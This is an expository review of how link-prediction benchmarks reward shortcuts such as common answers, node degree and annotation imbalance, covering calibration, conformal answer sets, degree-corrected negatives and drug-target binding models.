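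Better data and tools exist. *Rule2Text* (2025), a study of how to explain logical rules in plain language, uses two large extracts from Freebase that leave out reverse triples. One keeps the mediator nodes, so a city's climate in January stays linked to its temperature. *KGATE* (2026), a software package for training embedding models, automates much of the audit by looking for near-duplicate, near-reverse-duplicate and Cartesian product relations in any graph, as Akrami and colleagues define them, and deleting the training triples that would reveal test answers.

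## Common answers that become confident wrong predictions

Some relations in FB15k-237 nearly always have the same answer, such as the one that links a film to the currency of its budget. Rossi and colleagues found that the currency is the US dollar in 1,164 of the 1,210 training facts and in 146 of the 151 test facts. The models they tested ranked the dollar first for all 146 of those test facts and never ranked the right currency first for the other five.

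A rule that always answers "dollar" would have done just as well, with a Hits@1 of 96.7%. Training pushes a model towards this rule. Suppose a model gives the dollar the same probability p for every film. Under a logistic loss, each of the 1,164 dollar films pulls p up with strength 1 − p, and each of the other 46 films pulls it down with strength p. The pulls balance when 1,164(1 − p) = 46p, so p = 0.962. The loss is then 0.04 for a dollar film and 3.27 for any other, but the others are so rare that the average is only 0.16. Learning what sets the 46 films apart can therefore reduce the average loss by at most 0.16.

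This model predicts "dollar" with 96% confidence whether a film's budget is in dollars or pounds.

Five films are a small sample, but the pattern is not limited to currencies. Rossi and Matinata (2020) noted in *Knowledge Graph Embeddings* that the vast majority of nationality facts in FB15k's test set name the United States. A model that learns to predict only US citizens can therefore score as well as, or even better than, one that tries to learn nationality in detail.

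### Three kinds of predictable answer

Rossi and colleagues define three types of bias. The definitions below are for a missing tail, and those for a missing head work the same way.

A tail t is dominant for a relation r if more than 75% of the training triples with r have t as their tail. One example is the dollar, which is the tail in 96% of the training triples for its relation. Another would be "male" as the answer to a query about Barack Obama's gender, if most people with a recorded gender in the training data were men.

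A relation r can have a default tail only when a head may have several tails. A tail t is the default if more than half of the heads that appear with r have t among their tails. Suppose a graph lists three languages for each of 100 people, and 80 of the people speak English. English appears in only 80 of the 300 triples (27%), so it isn't dominant, but it is the default because it is a correct answer for 80% of the people.

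The remaining type involves a second relation, s. A prediction (h, r, t) is biased if the training data contain (h, s, t) and r holds for more than half of the entity pairs linked by s. In FB15k, for example, the producer of a TV programme is almost always its creator too. The near-duplicate relations in YAGO3-10 also meet this definition.

The thresholds are conventions, and a relation whose commonest answer covers 74% of its triples would not count as biased. With these thresholds, the shares of affected test predictions are:

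| Dataset | Dominant answer | Default answer | Implied by another relation | Any of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | 2.5% | 8.0% | 14.2% | 21.3% |
| FB15k-237 | 4.4% | 5.5% | 0% | 9.8% |
| YAGO3-10 | 2.8% | 0.1% | 51.2% | 54.1% |

WN18 and WN18RR have no affected predictions, although symmetric and inverse relations make many of their test queries easy.

### Removing the predictable answers from the test

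Rossi and colleagues then rescored the trained models without the affected predictions. On FB15k-237, ComplEx's Hits@1 fell from 27.2% to 20.5%, a relative drop of 24.6%. TransE's fell from 21.7% to 15.3%, a relative drop of 29.6%. The rule learner AnyBURL had a relative drop of 25.5%.

These are large losses for removing a tenth of the test. We can calculate from the published figures that ComplEx got about 3,570 of the 4,020 deleted predictions right. Its Hits@1 was therefore about 89% on the predictable answers, compared with 20.5% on everything else. The same calculation for TransE gives about 80% and 15.3%.

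On YAGO3-10, ComplEx fell by 62.9%, to 18.6%. Most of the drop came from the near-duplicate relations, but common answers contributed too. Dominant and default answers make up only 6% of the test predictions that no other relation implies, yet about a quarter of those that ComplEx got right.

The procedure is harsh in that it deletes a query only if the common answer is correct, and leaves the exceptions in. For the currency relation, it removes the 146 dollar films and keeps the other five, so Hits@1 drops from 96.7% to zero. A model that had learned something about currencies but still favoured the dollar in doubtful cases would also lose points. The drops therefore show where the models' correct answers are concentrated, but not how the models arrived at them. The five films with other currencies are more direct evidence of a shortcut, because the common answer is wrong for them.

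### Why a score is not a probability

Ranking metrics don't measure a model's confidence. *Evaluating the Calibration of Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Trustworthy Link Prediction* (Safavi, Koutra and Meij, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts Beyoncé's citizenship with confidence 0.91 for India, 0.04 for the USA and 0.02 for jazz music. The correct answer ranks second, which earns a respectable reciprocal rank of 1/2, even though its score is far below India's and barely above that of a musical genre.

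The usual way to turn scores into probabilities is the softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. Doubling every score keeps the ranking the same but changes the probabilities to 87%, 12% and 2%. A loss that rewards only the right order, such as the margin loss, does little to determine which of these sets of probabilities a model produces.

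Predicting accurate probabilities can also require larger embeddings. Badreddine and colleagues proved lower bounds on the embedding dimension that models with a dot-product output need to fit a given graph. The bound is usually much lower for rankings than for probabilities. Replacing the single softmax with a mixture of several improved the probabilities on large, dense graphs.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. The expected calibration error measures the mismatch by sorting n predictions into bins by confidence:

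$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here B is a bin, acc is the share of its predictions that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. The model that always answers "dollar" puts all 151 test films into one bin, with a confidence of 96.2% and an accuracy of 96.7%. Its calibration error is 0.005, close to perfect, but it is wrong about every film with another currency. Calibration is measured on averages, so good overall calibration is little evidence of how a model does on the exceptions.

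*Probability Calibration for Knowledge Graph Embedding Models* (Tabacof and Costabello, 2019) found that popular embedding models were uncalibrated and corrected them with two standard methods. Platt scaling passes each score z through a logistic curve, σ(az + b), with a and b fitted on held-out data. Isotonic regression, which worked best overall, fits a step function that never decreases. Either method can make the confidence more accurate on average. But each applies the same increasing function to every candidate, so if a model scores the dollar above the pound for a British film, neither method can move the pound above the dollar.

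### How the choice of negatives changes the verdict

Measuring calibration requires negatives as well as true triples, and the result depends on how researchers generate the negatives. Suppose a model gives 100 true triples a confidence of about 80%. If only five negatives score that high, about 95% of the triples at this level are true and the model looks underconfident. If the negatives are harder and 300 of them score that high, only 25% of the triples are true and the same model looks badly overconfident.

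Pezeshkpour and colleagues found this kind of reversal in practice. They tested DistMult, RotatE and TuckER on YAGO3-10 with three kinds of artificial negatives: those using random entities, those using entities that had appeared with the same relation, and the hardest kind, which used the highest-scoring entity of the wrong type. The models generally looked underconfident, and which one looked best calibrated depended on the negatives. RotatE seemed well calibrated only on the hardest kind. DistMult's accuracy at labeling triples true or false was 94.9% with random negatives and 45.5% with the hardest ones.

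They then collected the ten highest-scoring answers from RotatE and from TuckER in each direction for 1,000 test triples, and labelled the resulting 28,364 triples using simple rules and crowd workers. Only 2,976 were true. On this dataset, called YAGO3-TC, the models were overconfident. DistMult, with cut-offs tuned on random negatives, labelled 29.4% of the triples correctly. Tuning the cut-offs on human-labelled data instead raised this to 85.6%, and RotatE reached 88.6%, but both scores were below the 89.5% that would come from calling every triple false.

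Safavi and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked models which relation links two given entities. When they counted every unrecorded triple as false, standard corrections reduced the calibration error to one or two percentage points. They then had crowd workers check 1,152 predictions that were missing from the graph but had a confidence of at least 80%. Of these, 29.5% of the uncorrected models' predictions and 54.9% of the corrected models' predictions were true, both far below the stated confidence. One corrected model assigned 96% confidence to the claim that the game designer Shigeru Miyamoto was the architect of a Mario video game.

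Part of this gap arises because the check covers only predictions that don't match a recorded fact. If a calibrated model makes 100 predictions with 90% confidence, about 90 match a recorded fact, and the check looks only at the other ten or so, which are much more likely to be wrong. But someone completing a graph has the same problem, since they need the facts that aren't recorded.

Calibrated confidence can still help people who check the predictions. In another experiment by Safavi and colleagues, participants chose the right relation from five candidates and had to cite Wikidata or Wikipedia. Those who saw calibrated confidence scores were right 91.8% of the time and took 32 seconds per answer, compared with 89.8% and 37 seconds for those who didn't. The model's top choice was right only 62.7% of the time, so participants often overruled it.

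### Sets of answers with a guarantee

A model can also return a set of answers that is large enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability. *Conformalized Answer Set Prediction for Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) does this with conformal prediction, a general statistical method. The method scores how poorly the true answer in each of n held-out triples fits the model's predictions, for example as 1 minus the answer's softmax probability. For a 90% guarantee, it sorts these scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. It then returns every entity whose score for a new query is at or below the threshold. If the new query comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time, however poor the model's probabilities are.

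The conformal method reached its target coverage on the benchmarks. On FB15k, adding entities in order of ComplEx's softmax probability until the probabilities totalled 90% produced sets that contained the right answer only 28% of the time. The conformal sets contained it 90% of the time, with 37 entities on average, whereas a list of fixed length needed 414. On WN18, ComplEx's conformal sets averaged 1.1 entities, but the reverse triples in the training data make this much less impressive. *Conformal Path Reasoning*, a 2026 paper, extends the approach to questions that need several linked facts.

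The guarantee does not help with the currency exceptions, because the held-out data have the same bias. If 962 of 1,000 held-out films have dollar budgets and the model always gives the dollar a probability of 96%, the value (one minus the probability given to the correct currency) is 0.04 for the dollar films and above 0.96 for the others. For a 90% guarantee, the threshold is the 901st smallest value, which is 0.04, so the method returns only the dollar for every film. This is right for 96% of films, above the guaranteed 90%, but wrong for every film with another currency. A 99% guarantee would add some other currencies, but the method would still return the same list for every film.

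A later paper, *Predicate-Conditional Conformalized Answer Sets for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* by Zhu, Hernández and colleagues, points out that the original guarantee is an average over all queries and seeks one for each relation separately. This stops a model from offsetting poor coverage of one relation with good coverage of another. But coverage of the currency relation already exceeds 90% with the dollar as the only answer, so the method would still return only the dollar. Protecting the exceptions would take a separate guarantee for films with other currencies, and enough of those films to calibrate it. A held-out set like FB15k-237's test set has five such films. The method would then need the sixth smallest of five values, which doesn't exist, so it would have to return every entity in the graph.

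Even the average guarantee would fail if the model were used on a different collection of films. If only 30% of the new films had dollar budgets, the one-answer sets would be right 30% of the time. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee may fail when the data change. They were working on a correction for cases where the mix of queries changes in a known way but the distribution of answers to each query stays the same.

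### Whether disagreement between models gives a warning

If several models give different answers to a query, at least some of them must be wrong, so disagreement might serve as a warning. Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (*Oracle, will I ever learn?*, 2026) measured how much link predictors differ. They trained 12 models, including TransE, ComplEx and AnyBURL, up to 20 times each with different random seeds. For each query, they took the best rank that any run gave the correct answer. On FB15k-237, this raised the MRR to 0.69, compared with an average of 0.41 for single runs of the best model, the graph neural network NBFNet. Even runs of the same model often succeeded on different queries.

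The correct answer had appeared with the same relation a median of 966 times in training for easy queries, which every run got right, and 5 times for hard queries, which no run got right. When one query was drawn at random from each group, the easy one had the more common answer about 95% of the time. Common answers may not be the whole explanation, since the hard queries also tended to have many more valid answers. On WN18RR, the commonness of the answer mattered much less, but a different shortcut separated the two groups. The reverse triple was in the training set for 97.8% of the easy queries and none of the hard ones.

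The study counted agreement on correct answers, so it doesn't show how often models agree on the same wrong one. The currency relation suggests that they sometimes do. Every model that Rossi and colleagues tested failed on the five exceptions, and the dollar is the most likely wrong answer. If so, the models all made the same mistake. Disagreement can reveal errors that depend on the random seed or the model's design, but a bias in the shared training data affects all the models alike. Méroué and colleagues suggest training models on different regions of the graph, which might make their disagreements more informative.

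A simpler check, which needs only one model, is to ask the same question about a few dozen random films. If the answer and its confidence hardly change, they don't depend on the film.

### When the common answer is a reasonable guess

If a graph contains no useful information about a film, "dollar" is the best guess for its currency and 96% is the right confidence. On this view, the models have correctly learned how common each currency is.

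That defence fails when the graph contains relevant evidence. Without it, the odds are 1,164 to 46 in favour of the dollar, or about 25 to 1. Suppose the graph also records where films come from, and that 20 of the 46 exceptions and 10 of the 1,164 dollar films are Indian. The odds for an Indian film are then 2 to 1 against the dollar. A model that still answers "dollar" with 96% confidence for such a film has failed to learn this from the data. Weaker evidence against the dollar might leave it as the top answer, but should still lower the model's confidence.

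It is unclear whether FB15k-237 contains such evidence for the five test films. The facts about them may be among those that Rossi and colleagues suspected nobody could infer from the training data, in which case the models' predictions were wrong but not unreasonable.

The defence also depends on 96% being the right figure for the films in question. That is the share among films whose currency is already in the dataset, and Rossi and colleagues trace much of the imbalance in such datasets to selecting the most-mentioned entities. A link predictor is meant to fill in missing facts, which may well concern less famous films from other countries. If 60% of 1,000 such films had dollar budgets, entering "dollar" for all of them would add 400 false records. It would also raise the dollar's share of the data from 96.2% to 97.9%, making "dollar" an even stronger default answer, regardless of the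 film, for the next model trained on the graph.

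## Node degree as a substitute for learning structure

A model that answers "dollar" for every film relies on how common that answer is. Graphs with only one kind of link, such as friendships or citations, allow a similar shortcut. A node's degree is the number of links it has, and a model can score well by predicting links between high-degree nodes without learning anything else about them.

Researchers usually test models on such graphs by hiding a random share of the links and drawing an equal number of random unconnected pairs as negatives. The model scores both groups, and the researchers report the AUC.

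### Why the usual test rewards degree

A node with k links appears k times in a graph's list of links. It is therefore k times as likely to be at the end of a hidden link as a node that has only one. If p(k) is the share of nodes with degree k, and ⟨k⟩ is the average degree, the share of hidden-link ends with degree k is

$$p_{\text{pos}}(k) = \frac{k\,p(k)}{\langle k \rangle}$$

The negatives come from the list of nodes, where each node appears once, so their ends have degree k with probability p(k).

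Suppose a graph has 90 nodes of degree 1 and 10 hubs of degree 11. The hubs are 10% of the nodes but have 110 of the 200 link ends, or 55%. If the links join these ends at random, about 30% of links join two hubs, 50% join a hub to a one-link node, and 20% join two one-link nodes. Among random pairs of nodes, the corresponding shares are about 1%, 18% and 81%.

The simplest way to exploit this is to multiply the degrees of the two nodes, a score known as preferential attachment. It gives 121 to a pair of hubs, 11 to a mixed pair and 1 to a pair of one-link nodes. With ties counting as half, a hidden link between hubs beats 99.5% of the negatives, a mixed link beats 90% and a link between one-link nodes beats 40.5%. The AUC is

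$$0.30 \times 0.995 + 0.50 \times 0.90 + 0.20 \times 0.405 = 0.83$$

For simplicity, the score here uses degrees from the whole graph, whereas a real test would use only the training links. The score doesn't use which nodes share neighbours or belong to the same group.

Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*, derived the AUC of this score for graphs whose degrees follow a log-normal distribution. Their integral simplifies to

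$$\text{AUC} = \Phi(\sigma)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of degree and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every node has the same degree, σ is 0 and the AUC is 0.5. It rises to 0.84 when σ is 1 and to 0.98 when σ is 2. The derivation assumes that the degrees at the two ends of a link are independent, but it still described the results on real graphs well.

Aiyappa and colleagues then tested 26 methods on 90 graphs, hiding a quarter of the links each time. Preferential attachment had an average AUC of 0.83 and ranked 13th, one place above the graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard graph neural network.

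Testing on more negatives does not solve the problem. *Evaluating Link Prediction Methods* (2015) advised researchers to test on every unconnected pair rather than a sample whenever possible. That removes sampling error, but most unconnected pairs still consist of low-degree nodes. *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) found that preferential attachment had an average AUC across eight networks of 0.774 against all unconnected pairs and 0.773 against a random sample of them.

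Some other metrics also favour high-degree nodes. *A Topological Perspective on Demystifying GNN-Based Link Prediction Performance* (2023) derived how scores depend on degree even for an untrained model. Suppose a node has d missing neighbours in a graph of N nodes, and the model suggests K nodes at random. On average, Kd/N suggestions are right, so expected precision, the share of suggestions that are right, is d/N, which increases with d. Expected recall, the share of missing neighbours found, is K/N regardless of the node's degree.

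### Drawing negatives with the same degrees

Aiyappa and colleagues proposed giving the negatives the same degree bias as the hidden links. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Hide a random share of the links, as in the usual test.
2. Make a list in which each node appears once for every link it has.
3. Draw two entries from the list at random.
4. Keep the pair as a negative if the nodes are different, unconnected and not already a chosen pair. Otherwise, draw again.
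5. Continue until there are as many negatives as hidden links.

With these degree-corrected negatives, the average AUC of preferential attachment fell from 0.83 to 0.54, the lowest of the 26 methods. It probably stayed slightly above 0.5 because step 4 rejects connected pairs, many of which are pairs of hubs. The effect is larger in small, dense graphs. In the 100-node example, about 30 of the 45 possible hub pairs are linked, so preferential attachment would still score about 0.59.

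The ranking of the other methods changed too:

| Method | Rank with random negatives | Rank with degree-corrected negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Local path index (counts short paths) | 2 | 10 |
| GIN (graph neural network) | 9 | 20 |
| Preferential attachment | 13 | 26 |
| GCN (graph neural network) | 14 | 2 |
| node2vec (random-walk embedding) | 17 | 5 |
| DeepWalk (random-walk embedding) | 21 | 7 |

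The local path index probably dropped in the ranking because high-degree nodes have more short paths between them. The usual test was still partly right, since a graph attention network and a method based on local random walks were among the best in both rankings. Aiyappa and colleagues used standard settings throughout, so tuning each method might change the order.

They also had each method recommend 50 new neighbours for every node, which is closer to how a social network uses link prediction. The corrected ranking of the methods matched their ranking on this task better than the original ranking did. One likely reason is that all recommendations for a given node share that node's degree, so its degree can't help rank them, although the candidates' degrees still can.

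The choice of negatives affects training as well as testing, because a network that can separate links from negatives by degree is less likely to learn anything else. Aiyappa and colleagues trained graph neural networks on artificial graphs of 3,000 nodes with known communities, then grouped the nodes by their embeddings. Networks trained with degree-corrected negatives generally recovered the communities better, particularly GIN, GCN and GraphSAGE. The advantage was larger when degrees were more unequal.

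### Two checks from 2026

*Quantum-Classical Link Prediction on Dark Web Hyperlink Graphs* (Novák, Rečka and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,067 links among 383 sites on Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. Two groups of directory sites accounted for 94.8% of the links, while three quarters of all sites linked to no other site. A randomly chosen negative example, a pair of sites with no link between them, therefore usually started at a site with no outgoing links. Preferential attachment, which here multiplies the source's number of outgoing links by the target's number of incoming links, had an AUC of 0.976.

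Degree-corrected negatives reduced preferential attachment's score to 0.665. Novák and colleagues then matched each negative to a particular hidden link. They kept the link's source and, from the sites it did not link to, picked a new target whose number of incoming links was closest to the original target's. This cut the score to 0.550. Two other kinds of negative, designed to be hard because of their graph position or text, had raised it to 0.985 and 0.989, which shows that negatives can look difficult and still be easy to identify by degree.

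The matched test also separated models that had looked similar. Logistic regression on graph and text features scored 0.967 with random negatives but only 0.672 with matched ones. A graph autoencoder, a neural network that learns embeddings by reconstructing the graph's links, still scored 0.899 with matched negatives. The sites' links therefore had a predictable structure beyond degree, and the random test had barely shown which models had learned it.

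Zhang and Zhao show how degree can also account for small published improvements. They examined a method that combines a local similarity score, such as the number of shared neighbours, with PageRank, a measure of a node's importance. When they tested it against all unconnected pairs on eight networks, six of its seven versions gave no consistent improvement, and the seventh improved by only 0.0004. The method multiplied each score by a factor that changed it by at most 0.02%, and PageRank closely followed degree.

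Zhang and Zhao then tried a different measure of node importance, DomiRank, which did improve all seven scores, by 0.001 to 0.009. With degree-corrected negatives, six of the seven gains became losses of 0.007 to 0.012, while preferential attachment gained 0.0006. Zhang and Zhao explain that much of the original gain came from ranking pairs with no shared neighbours by the importance of their nodes, which no longer helps when the nodes in the negative pairs are equally important.

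The performance of the underlying similarity scores fell much less with corrected negatives. One of them, resource allocation, adds 1/degree for every neighbour that two nodes share. Its AUC fell from 0.922 to 0.853, while that of preferential attachment fell from 0.774 to 0.508. Shared neighbours therefore carry information beyond degree.

### Which degree matters in a knowledge graph

An entity's popularity can help in knowledge graph tests too. Shomer, Jin and colleagues (2023) found in *Toward Degree Bias in Embedding-Based Knowledge Graph Completion* that, on FB15k-237, the degree of the entity to be predicted affected the MRR much more than the degree of the entity in the query.

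They then separated the links that point to the correct answer into those with the query's relation and those with other relations. The number of links with the query's relation, which they call the tail-relation degree, had a much larger effect. For example, Germany will be hard to predict for (Europe, has_country, ?) if it appears only once as the answer to a has_country query, even if it has many other links in the graph.

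ConvE's MRR rose with the number of times the correct answer had appeared with the relation in training, from 0.073 for zero times to 0.124 for one to nine, 0.350 for 10 to 49, and 0.710 for 50 or more. This effect is closely related to that of common answers, since a relation's dominant answer necessarily has a high tail-relation degree.

A model can score poorly on rare answers without using a shortcut, because rare entities also give it less to learn from. Jiang and Chen (2025), in *A Mechanistic Study on the Impact of Entity Degree Distribution*, found evidence of this in models that use text descriptions to predict links for new entities. They measured how well the embeddings placed entities with similar links near each other, and high-degree entities averaged 0.535 while low-degree ones averaged 0.166. High-degree entities also had more influence on the network's weights during training.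 Accuracy peaked before the model had finished fitting the low-degree entities, and they suggest that training longer would overfit the high-degree ones.

They also trained and tested models on 50 samples of the graph and found that MRR tended to be higher when degrees were more unequal (a correlation of about 0.6). The samples contained from half to nearly all of the graph's entities, so inequality may not be the only cause. But when they compared a pair of graphs, the average embedding quality was no higher in the more unequal one (0.375 against 0.392). A higher score on an unequal graph may therefore mean only that more of the test concerns popular entities.

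Shomer and colleagues tried to improve predictions for rare answers by adding artificial training examples. For (Europe, has_country, Germany), their method, KG-Mixup, picks another triple with the same tail, such as (Belgium, borders, Germany). It blends the embeddings of the two heads and of the two relations:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \lambda \mathbf{h}_1 + (1-\lambda)\mathbf{h}_2, \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{r}} = \lambda \mathbf{r}_1 + (1-\lambda)\mathbf{r}_2$$

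where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training on the blended triple gives the model another example with Germany as the answer.

On FB15k-237, KG-Mixup raised ConvE's MRR from 0.124 to 0.139 for answers seen one to nine times with the relation, and from 0.330 to 0.343 overall. About half of the overall gain came from averaging the model's weights over training. Repeating the rare triples instead lowered the overall MRR to 0.305. With KG-Mixup, the gap between rare and common answers remained almost as large as before.

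### How rare candidates changed a model ranking

The mix of common and rare entities in a benchmark can affect which model appears better. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) tested this on WN18RR. WordNet groups words into synsets, or sets of synonyms, and 112,199 synsets have at least one link of the types used in WN18RR. The benchmark contains only 41,105 of them. The other 71,094 are rarer, with a median of two training links instead of four, and about half have only one.

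Li trained five embedding models and a popularity baseline on the larger graph. Li then tested each on the same 6,266 queries twice, once with only the benchmark's synsets as candidates and once with all synsets. The training and the correct answers stayed the same, so only the wrong candidates differed.

DistMult beat ConvE by 0.0057 in AUC on the benchmark's candidates, but ConvE won by 0.0104 on the full set. The AUC on the full set is a weighted average of the AUCs on the two groups of candidates, so the difference between two models is

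$$\Delta_{\text{all}} \approx (1-W)\,\Delta_{\text{kept}} + W\,\Delta_{\text{excluded}}$$

where W is the average share of candidates that the benchmark leaves out, 0.634. ConvE was 0.0057 behind on the kept candidates and 0.0196 ahead on the excluded ones, which gives 0.366 × (−0.0057) + 0.634 × 0.0196 ≈ 0.010.

Li next reweighted the excluded synsets to match the benchmark's degree distribution. ConvE's lead disappeared and DistMult was ahead by 0.0034, although the 95% interval ran from 0.0082 in DistMult's favour to 0.0014 in ConvE's. The reversal therefore depended on the large number of rare candidates. Li interprets this as sensitivity to the mix of degrees but does not claim to have found the mechanism.

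The popularity baseline ranked candidates by how often they had filled the same position in the relation. Its AUC was 0.620 against the benchmark's synsets and about 0.70 against the excluded ones, which shows how much rare candidates can raise a simple rule's score. Its MRR was only 0.022, compared with 0.44 or more for ConvE and DistMult, so it rarely ranked the right answer first.

This was the only reversal among 15 pairs of models, and Li did not adjust the intervals for the number of comparisons. DistMult's lead on the benchmark was clear in only two of five training runs. DistMult also had the higher MRR on both sets of candidates. The result suggests caution about small differences in AUC, but it gives little reason to think that most rankings on WN18RR would change.

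### When degree is a fair predictor

Degree can be real evidence that a link exists. In the 100-node example, about two thirds of all hub pairs have a link, compared with about 0.5% of pairs of one-link nodes, so a model should predict more links between hubs. Evaluation with degree-corrected negatives doesn't reward this, so it can make a useful predictor look worthless.

The objection is strongest for growing networks, where popular nodes often attract new links because they are popular. *What Do Temporal Graph Learning Models Learn?* (2025) examined models that predict future links and found that all of them had learned this pattern. For pairs with no link in training, the average predicted probability of a link rose from about 0.1 for low-degree nodes to between 0.6 and 0.7 for the highest-degree nodes. The study notes that simple popularity rules can perform comparably to the best models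 on such tasks.

Even there, total degree can be a poor measure of current popularity. *Trend prediction in temporal bipartite networks* (2013), which used data on films and news stories, points out that interest in an item fades and that its recent gain in links may be a better guide. A model that learns to tell rising nodes from fading ones has therefore learned more than degree. In *Link Prediction in evolving networks based on the popularity of nodes*, Wang, Zhou and Fu (2016) improved predictions on four networks by accounting for popularity while reducing the influence of important nodes that had become inactive.

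The case for degree is weaker when the aim is to find links that already exist but are missing from the data. *Rethinking Sampling Strategy in Link Prediction* (Bi, Deng and colleagues, 2026) varied which links it hid in 45 networks. All eight tested methods did best when the hidden links tended to involve high-degree nodes, although hiding too many such links left too little to learn from. The paper cites earlier evidence that links missing from real data more often join low-degree nodes. If so, hiding links at random makes the test easier than the real task and overstates how useful degree is.

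Reporting both kinds of test, with preferential attachment as a baseline in each, would show how well a model predicts links overall and how much it adds beyond what degree predicts. For growing networks, Zhang and Zhao suggest training on earlier links and testing on later ones, which would show whether popularity predicts new links.

Degree can predict future links well and still be a poor basis for recommendations. Aiyappa and colleagues warn that recommending well-connected people or frequently cited papers gives them still more links, which makes degree look even more predictive in the next round of data. In biomedical graphs, a drug or protein may have a high degree simply because researchers have studied it more than others.

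## Drug-target binding and other biomedical graphs

Many drugs work by binding to a protein in the body, so drug discovery often starts with a search for molecules that bind a chosen protein. Laboratory tests and physics simulations are slow, so researchers train models to predict binding from the protein's amino-acid sequence and the molecule's SMILES string, a standard text notation for chemical structure. A small molecule that may bind a protein is called a ligand.

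Predicting drug-target binding is link prediction on a network with proteins on one side and ligands on the other, where each link is a laboratory record for one pair. A record counts as binding if the measured dissociation constant, which is low for tight binding, falls below a threshold. The negatives can therefore be real measurements, unlike the made-up negatives in most of the graphs discussed so far. Binding depends on the chemistry of the two molecules, but a model can also guess the answer from other records of the same protein or ligand.

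### Molecules with only one kind of record

Chatterjee, Walters and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the generalizability of protein-ligand binding predictions with AI-Bind*, examined the training data of DeepPurpose, a deep learning toolkit for predicting drug-target binding. The data come from BindingDB, a public database.

| | Only binding records | Only non-binding records | Both kinds | Total |
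|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ligands | 3,084 | 6,539 | 793 | 10,416 |
| Proteins | 168 | 556 | 667 | 1,391 |

Chatterjee and colleagues call this annotation imbalance. They measure it with the degree ratio, the share of a node's records that are positive:

$$\rho_i = \frac{k_i^+}{k_i^+ + k_i^-}$$

A ligand with one binding record and two non-binding records has a ratio of 0.33. For 92% of the ligands and 52% of the proteins, the ratio is exactly 0 or 1.

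If a ligand has ten records, all non-binding, and a random split puts two of them in the test set, a model that has learned "this molecule never binds" gets both right without using any information about the two proteins. The number of records also helps predict binding, because proteins with more records tend to bind more tightly. The correlation between a protein's number of records and its average dissociation constant was −0.47.

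### A baseline that ignores chemistry

To find out how far such patterns could take a model, Chatterjee and colleagues built a baseline that uses only the number of binding and non-binding records of each node. It assumes that the network is as random as those numbers allow. For a ligand i and a protein j that both appear in the training data, its equations simplify to

$$P(\text{binding}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_i + b_j)}}$$

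where a depends on the ligand and b on the protein. The formula can express that a ligand binds often or that a protein binds often, but not that this ligand fits this protein. It ranks the ligands in the same order for every protein.

In ordinary cross-validation, which takes turns testing on each fifth of the records, the best DeepPurpose model and the baseline both had an AUC of 0.86. Chatterjee and colleagues then separated the test pairs by what the model had seen in training:

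| Test pairs | DeepPurpose, AUC | Network-only baseline, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Known ligand, known protein | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Known ligand, new protein | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| New ligand, new protein | 0.61 | 0.50 |

For a new protein, the baseline returns the ligand's degree ratio, which was enough for an AUC of 0.77. When the protein and ligand are both new, it gives every pair the same probability, the overall share of binding records, so its AUC must be 0.5. That share is about 15%, according to the counts in the preprint *AI-Bind* (Chatterjee, Walters and colleagues, 2021).

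Two models can reach the same score in different ways, so Chatterjee and colleagues also tested whether DeepPurpose relied on chemical information. They gave each ligand another ligand's SMILES string and each protein another protein's sequence, but left the binding records unchanged. The strings could then only identify the molecules. DeepPurpose's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.84, so the correct chemistry had added at most 0.02. Its predictions for a protein also correlated with the protein's degree ratio at 0.94.

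DeepPurpose's 0.61 on new pairs suggests that it had learned a little chemistry, although the result varied by about 0.07 between folds. MolTrans, a more recent model that breaks molecules into substructures, had an AUC of 0.95 on known pairs but only 0.57 when both the drug and the target were new. It had evidently learned more than the totals for each node, but this did not transfer to new drugs and targets.

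The degree ratio carries some information, since some proteins do bind more kinds of molecule than others. But it can't help a chemist find a molecule that binds one particular protein better than it binds others.

### Distant pairs as negatives

The remedy, a set of methods called AI-Bind, changes both the negatives and the source of the chemical features.

Chatterjee and colleagues chose negatives using distances in the network of known binding pairs. If ligand A binds protein 1, and ligand B binds proteins 1 and 2, then A is three links away from protein 2. Measured binding gets weaker with distance, and pairs more than seven links apart bind so weakly on average that they count as non-binding. For training, they randomly chose negatives from pairs seven links apart, then removed every node that still had only binding or only non-binding records. Their test negatives were pairs at least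 11 links apart and pairs measured as non-binding.

The features come from models pre-trained on 19.9 million compounds and 546,790 proteins, without any binding records. These models treat fragments of a molecule, or runs of three amino acids, like words in a sentence, and learn which ones occur together. A small neural network called VecNet then learns to predict binding from these vectors. Because the vectors don't come from the binding data, they can't encode how often a molecule is recorded as binding.

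On the new dataset, with both ligand and protein unseen, the results were:

| Model | AUC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| VecNet | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| DeepPurpose | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| MolTrans | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Network-only baseline | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, gives more weight to the top of the ranking. Unlike the AUC's, its chance level depends on the share of true links in the test set.

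DeepPurpose improved only from 0.61 to 0.65 with the new negatives, so the pre-trained features probably account for more of VecNet's advantage than the negatives do, although its architecture also differs. Chatterjee and colleagues report improvements over DeepPurpose of 24% in AUC and 74% in AUPRC. These figures appear to compare VecNet on the new test with DeepPurpose on the old one, where a random classifier would score an AUPRC of only 0.30. When both models are compared on the same test, the improvements are 16% and 25%. The test negatives were also chosen partly by network distance, so some of the score may measure how well VecNet reproduces that rule.

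### Checks by docking and experiment

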